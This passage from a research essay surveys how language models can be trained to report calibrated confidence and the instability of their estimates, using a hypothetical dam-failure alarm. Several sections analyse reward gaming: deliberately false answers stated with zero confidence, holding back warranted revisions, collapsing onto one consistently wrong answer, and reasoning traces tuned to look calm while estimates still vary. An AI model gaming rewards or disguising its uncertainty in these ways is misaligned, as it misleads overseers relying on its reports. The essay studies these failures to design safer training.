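Researchers have tried several variations. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) measures how much ten answers disagree and trains the model to express that disagreement in words, on a five-level scale. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) trains a separate predictor to estimate how much the meaning of a model's answers will vary. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe reads the model's confidence from its internal state, the model learns to state the same figure, and the developers then remove the probe.

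This kind of training can also change the answers. Cacioli's retrained model got 50 per cent of the trivia questions right, down from 57. Blandfort and Pawar had a related problem when they trained each model on records of its own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the recorded behaviour, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their old behaviour.

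Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a partial solution. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if a cue, such as a hint from the user, were removed, and penalised it for drifting from its original answers. All the training examples described the original model. Yet when the original and retrained models behaved differently, the explanations fitted the retrained model 79 per cent of the time on questions with hints, 82 per cent on moral judgements and 63 per cent on refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the original model better.

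### Explaining a revision

The same method could train a model to fill in the cause lines of an instability report. A developer would remove one message from the dam's log, rerun the model many times and record whether the estimate changed. The model would then learn to predict the result of each experiment.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) did this for thousands of oddities in models' ordinary replies. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When an investigating program renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently misled it.

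Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour. The training also helped on types of question the models had not seen before. Teaching them to write open-ended explanations gave weaker, mixed results. An instability report should therefore state causes in a form someone can test, such as "without the contractor's message, the estimate would be above 30 per cent", rather than give a free account of the model's thinking, which is harder to train and check.

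### Rewarding calibrated confidence

A model that describes its spread perfectly may still be wrong about the dam, so its training also has to reward accuracy. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and its confidence q in that answer, with the reward

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is a version of the Brier score.

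Suppose an answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If the model states 60 per cent, its expected reward is 0.36. If it states 95 per cent, the expected reward falls to about 0.24. In general, a model that states the true probability p that its answer is right has an expected reward of p², so finding better answers also increases its reward.

If the reward measured calibration alone, the model could earn a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly false and stating zero confidence in it. Under the combined reward, this strategy earns 0, less than the 0.36 for an honest attempt. Some other proper scoring rules would still favor the strategy. With the logarithmic rule, whose penalty has no upper limit, the honest attempt would earn about −0.07 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately false answer.

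Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining several texts, some of which the researchers had removed. The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right:

| Reward used in training | Right answers | Calibration error | Calibration error on unfamiliar kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
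| correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Calibration improved greatly with almost no loss of accuracy, but the average gap on unfamiliar questions was still large, at 21 points, and a failing dam would be unfamiliar to nearly any model. When the model reassessed the same answer several times, its confidence usually varied little. On unfamiliar questions, though, its confidence in answers that could not all be true often added up to more than 100 per cent.

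The dam model can't deliberately choose a false answer, because it only estimates the chance of an event that someone else has defined. Its score could still improve if the meaning of "failure" drifted towards something easier to predict, such as a jammed spillway gate, which is one reason to define the event precisely in the first line of the report.

### Removing drift and overreaction

Some training methods make the estimate itself steadier. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with their earlier answers in view. The average probabilities the models gave to the options drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. A coherent reporter's average should not move when it has learned nothing new.

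To remove the drift, the researchers ran the model forward several times and averaged its probabilities at a later answer. They held that average fixed and trained the model's earlier probabilities to match it. The training minimises a cross-entropy they call the self-consistency loss, −Σ p ln q, where p is the average later probability of each option and q is the earlier one. For example, if a model starts at 70 per cent for option A and later averages 55 per cent, the training moves the 70 towards 55.

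Kim and colleagues tested this on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and drift fell sharply on all three sets of questions. On one set, the Llama model was right 78 per cent of the time both before and after training when the question included a sample answer. With five sample answers, its calibration error on that set fell from 0.107 to 0.067. But on another set, with only one sample answer, the error after training was 0.194, worse than the 0.125 from simply asking the untrained model. Kim and colleagues warn that the method stabilises beliefs "regardless of their factual correctness". If option B is right, the training lowered the estimate for A from 70 to 55 per cent only by accident, and would just as readily have raised it.

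Overreaction to news requires a different remedy, because the correct revision depends on how informative the news is. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used series of numbers for which the ideal forecast was known. Each number's distance from the average was a fixed fraction of the previous number's distance, plus a random amount. When the fraction is zero, past numbers don't help predict future ones, so a good forecaster would never revise.

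The researchers showed Qwen3-32B 40 past values and asked it for the next two, then compared its errors with its revisions, using the same slope that economists use for human forecasters. A negative slope means that the model overreacts:

| Fraction carried over | Slope before training | Slope after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| 1 | −0.26 | −0.03 |

Before training, the model overreacted at all six fractions that Gao and colleagues tried. It overreacted most when past values were no help in predicting the next one, as people do in the same task. After training on about 30,000 examples of ideal forecasts, the remaining slopes could have been due to chance. The training cost a few hundred dollars. Earlier research that they cite had found that simply telling a model to be rational made little difference.

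They also tried share prices, where nobody knows the ideal forecast, and trained the model on what happened from 2001 to 2011. Before training, a 10 per cent rise in a share's price over the last month raised the model's forecast by about 4 points. After training, in tests on 2016 to 2024, the same rise lowered the forecast by about 1 point, in line with the tendency of monthly returns to reverse.

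Dams fail too rarely for the second approach. A developer could use simulated dams, whose true probability of failure is known, or more common events such as a high seepage rate. Neither method would help much if real failures looked different from the simulated ones.

### Steadier answers or better reports

Training a model to give stable estimates is different from training it to report how unstable its estimates are. Suppose the dam model's answers range from 5 to 55 per cent. Training for stability might bring them all close to 22 per cent, while the other kind of training would leave them scattered but have the model report that they vary.

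Training can change the confidence a model states without making its answers less decisive. In *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026), a model learned to state a confidence based on the results of its repeated attempts. Its stated confidence became lower, but the probabilities it gave to the words of its answers stayed as concentrated as before.

If the answers vary because of random noise, stability is an improvement. But if they vary because two gauges contradict each other, a model that always says 22 per cent hides a useful warning from the engineer. A developer should find out why the answers vary before trying to make them agree.

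### How a reward for steadiness backfires

The most direct way to keep a model's estimates steady is to penalise revisions. Suppose a developer subtracts the squared error of each estimate and the square of its revision from the model's reward. If the last estimate was 5 per cent and new evidence justifies 40, the model does best by reporting 22.5. It has learned to hold back half of the increase, much as some human forecasters hold back revisions to protect their reputations, and the engineer can't tell this 22.5 from a sincere one.

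Another method has the model answer a question many times and rewards every answer that matches the most common one, without checking whether it is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of training pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 100%, even if that answer is false. A model that gives the same wrong answer six times out of ten can end up giving it every time.

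This has happened in experiments. *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked Qwen2.5-7B on competition maths problems. Agreement rose much faster than when the model was trained on correct answers, but accuracy did not improve with it. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. By the end, the model answered almost every question with nearly random text followed by the same final answer.

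*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when training can use agreement in place of checked answers, and notes that researchers have not settled when this works. Such training is a serious risk for a danger alarm, because a model that always gives the same false reassurance passes every test of consistency.

A reward for accuracy works better. If a model's estimates scatter at random around the true probability, the scatter adds its variance to the expected squared error. At a true chance of 20 per cent, even a perfect forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.16, and random scatter with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points adds about 0.03. The model can therefore increase its expected reward by removing noise, but never by ignoring evidence.

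Scoring a model on accuracy as well as on predicting its own answers reduces its incentive to give the same estimate every time. Suppose the true chance of failure is 5 per cent on half of all nights and 35 per cent on the rest. A model that always says 20 per cent can predict its own answers perfectly, but its squared error is on average 0.0225 higher than that of a model that gives the true chance each night.

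If the range score has a large weight, a model might still benefit from freezing its answers. The honest range of 10 to 50 scored 50 earlier, while a frozen model would score 0, which is better. A developer could correct this by subtracting the best score that any range could have achieved on the same answers. The honest range and the frozen model would then both score 0, so freezing would bring no advantage. The falsely narrow range would score 73 and the range that covers everything would score 50. The correction works arithmetically, but nobody appears to have tried it in training.

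Training models to report their own instability would not solve the problem of rare dangers. If one dam in 10,000 fails in a day, a model that always puts the chance of failure at zero has an average squared error of only 0.0001, which is too small for training to correct reliably. A model that gives the same false reassurance every time would do well on both scores until a dam failed.

### Should training touch the reasoning trace?

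An instability report is easier to believe if the engineer can compare it with the reasoning trace, but training could make the trace a worse guide to how the model reached its estimate. If a developer rewards traces that look calm, the model can drop words such as "wait" and "perhaps" while its estimates vary as much as before. It can also add those words without being any less certain if the developer rewards visible doubt.

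If the reward ignores a model's trace, the trace can preserve useful evidence. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that was rewarded for agreement among its answers and learned to answer 0 to science problems. In one trace it correctly calculated 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. Anyone who read only the answers would have seen perfect agreement and missed the serious problem visible in the trace.

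A sensible precaution is to score only the estimate and the instability report, not the trace. Damani and colleagues use a reward of this kind, based on the final answer and the stated confidence. This is only a partial safeguard, because the same model writes both the trace and the report, so training that changes one can change the other. When Damani and colleagues first had their model imitate another model's written analyses of uncertainty, calibration improved, but accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell from 51 to 44 per cent.

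A developer can test whether instability training makes the model's traces less informative. Before training, readers try to predict from the traces which estimates would change if the model ran again. After training, they repeat the exercise with new traces. If their predictions get worse, the traces have lost information, even if the report has become more accurate. Whether instability training would have this effect is an open question.

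### Would a report help the people who read it?

Researchers have tested most of the components separately: stating confidence learned from repeated samples, predicting the effect of an edit, rewarding calibration, reducing drift and correcting overreaction. They mostly used small models and questions with known answers. Nobody appears to have used an interval score to train a model to predict the range of its own probability estimates, or trained a model to write a complete instability report. Nobody appears to have given such reports to overseers in an experiment either.

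An experiment with overseers could use simulated dams, so that the researchers know the true danger and whether the system is sound. They would recruit people who monitor dams or similar equipment and assign them at random to four groups:

| Group | What participants see |
|---|---|
| latest | only the latest estimate |
| history | every estimate and when it arrived |
| report | the history and an accurate instability report |
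| mismatched report | the history and a report whose causes and spread come from another night |

Each participant would judge 40 nights. The nights would vary in whether the dam is failing or safe, whether the system is sound or unstable, and whether the estimate swings several times or stays steady. Every combination should occur, including a failing dam with an unstable system. Participants would decide whether to move the campers and the patients, and could pay for an inspection first. The main measure would be how much avoidable harm their decisions cause, since people's ratings of trust can differ from what they do.

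The mismatched report matters most for interpreting the result. It looks just as candid as the accurate one but contains no true information about the night in question, like the shuffled targets in Cacioli's control. If both reports raise trust equally, participants are responding to the appearance of honesty, but if only the accurate report improves decisions, they are using its contents. After each night, half of each group should learn what happened, because people in earlier experiments noticed a bad adviser only when they were told the right answers.

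The experiment would not have to be very large. Suppose 30 per cent of decisions are wrong without the report and 25 per cent with it. The researchers would need about 1,250 independent decisions in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Decisions by the same person tend to resemble each other, so the researchers might need three times as many, or about 94 people per group. In a further round, participants should also have other work to do, because a nine-line report that helps someone with nothing else to do might go unread on a busy night.
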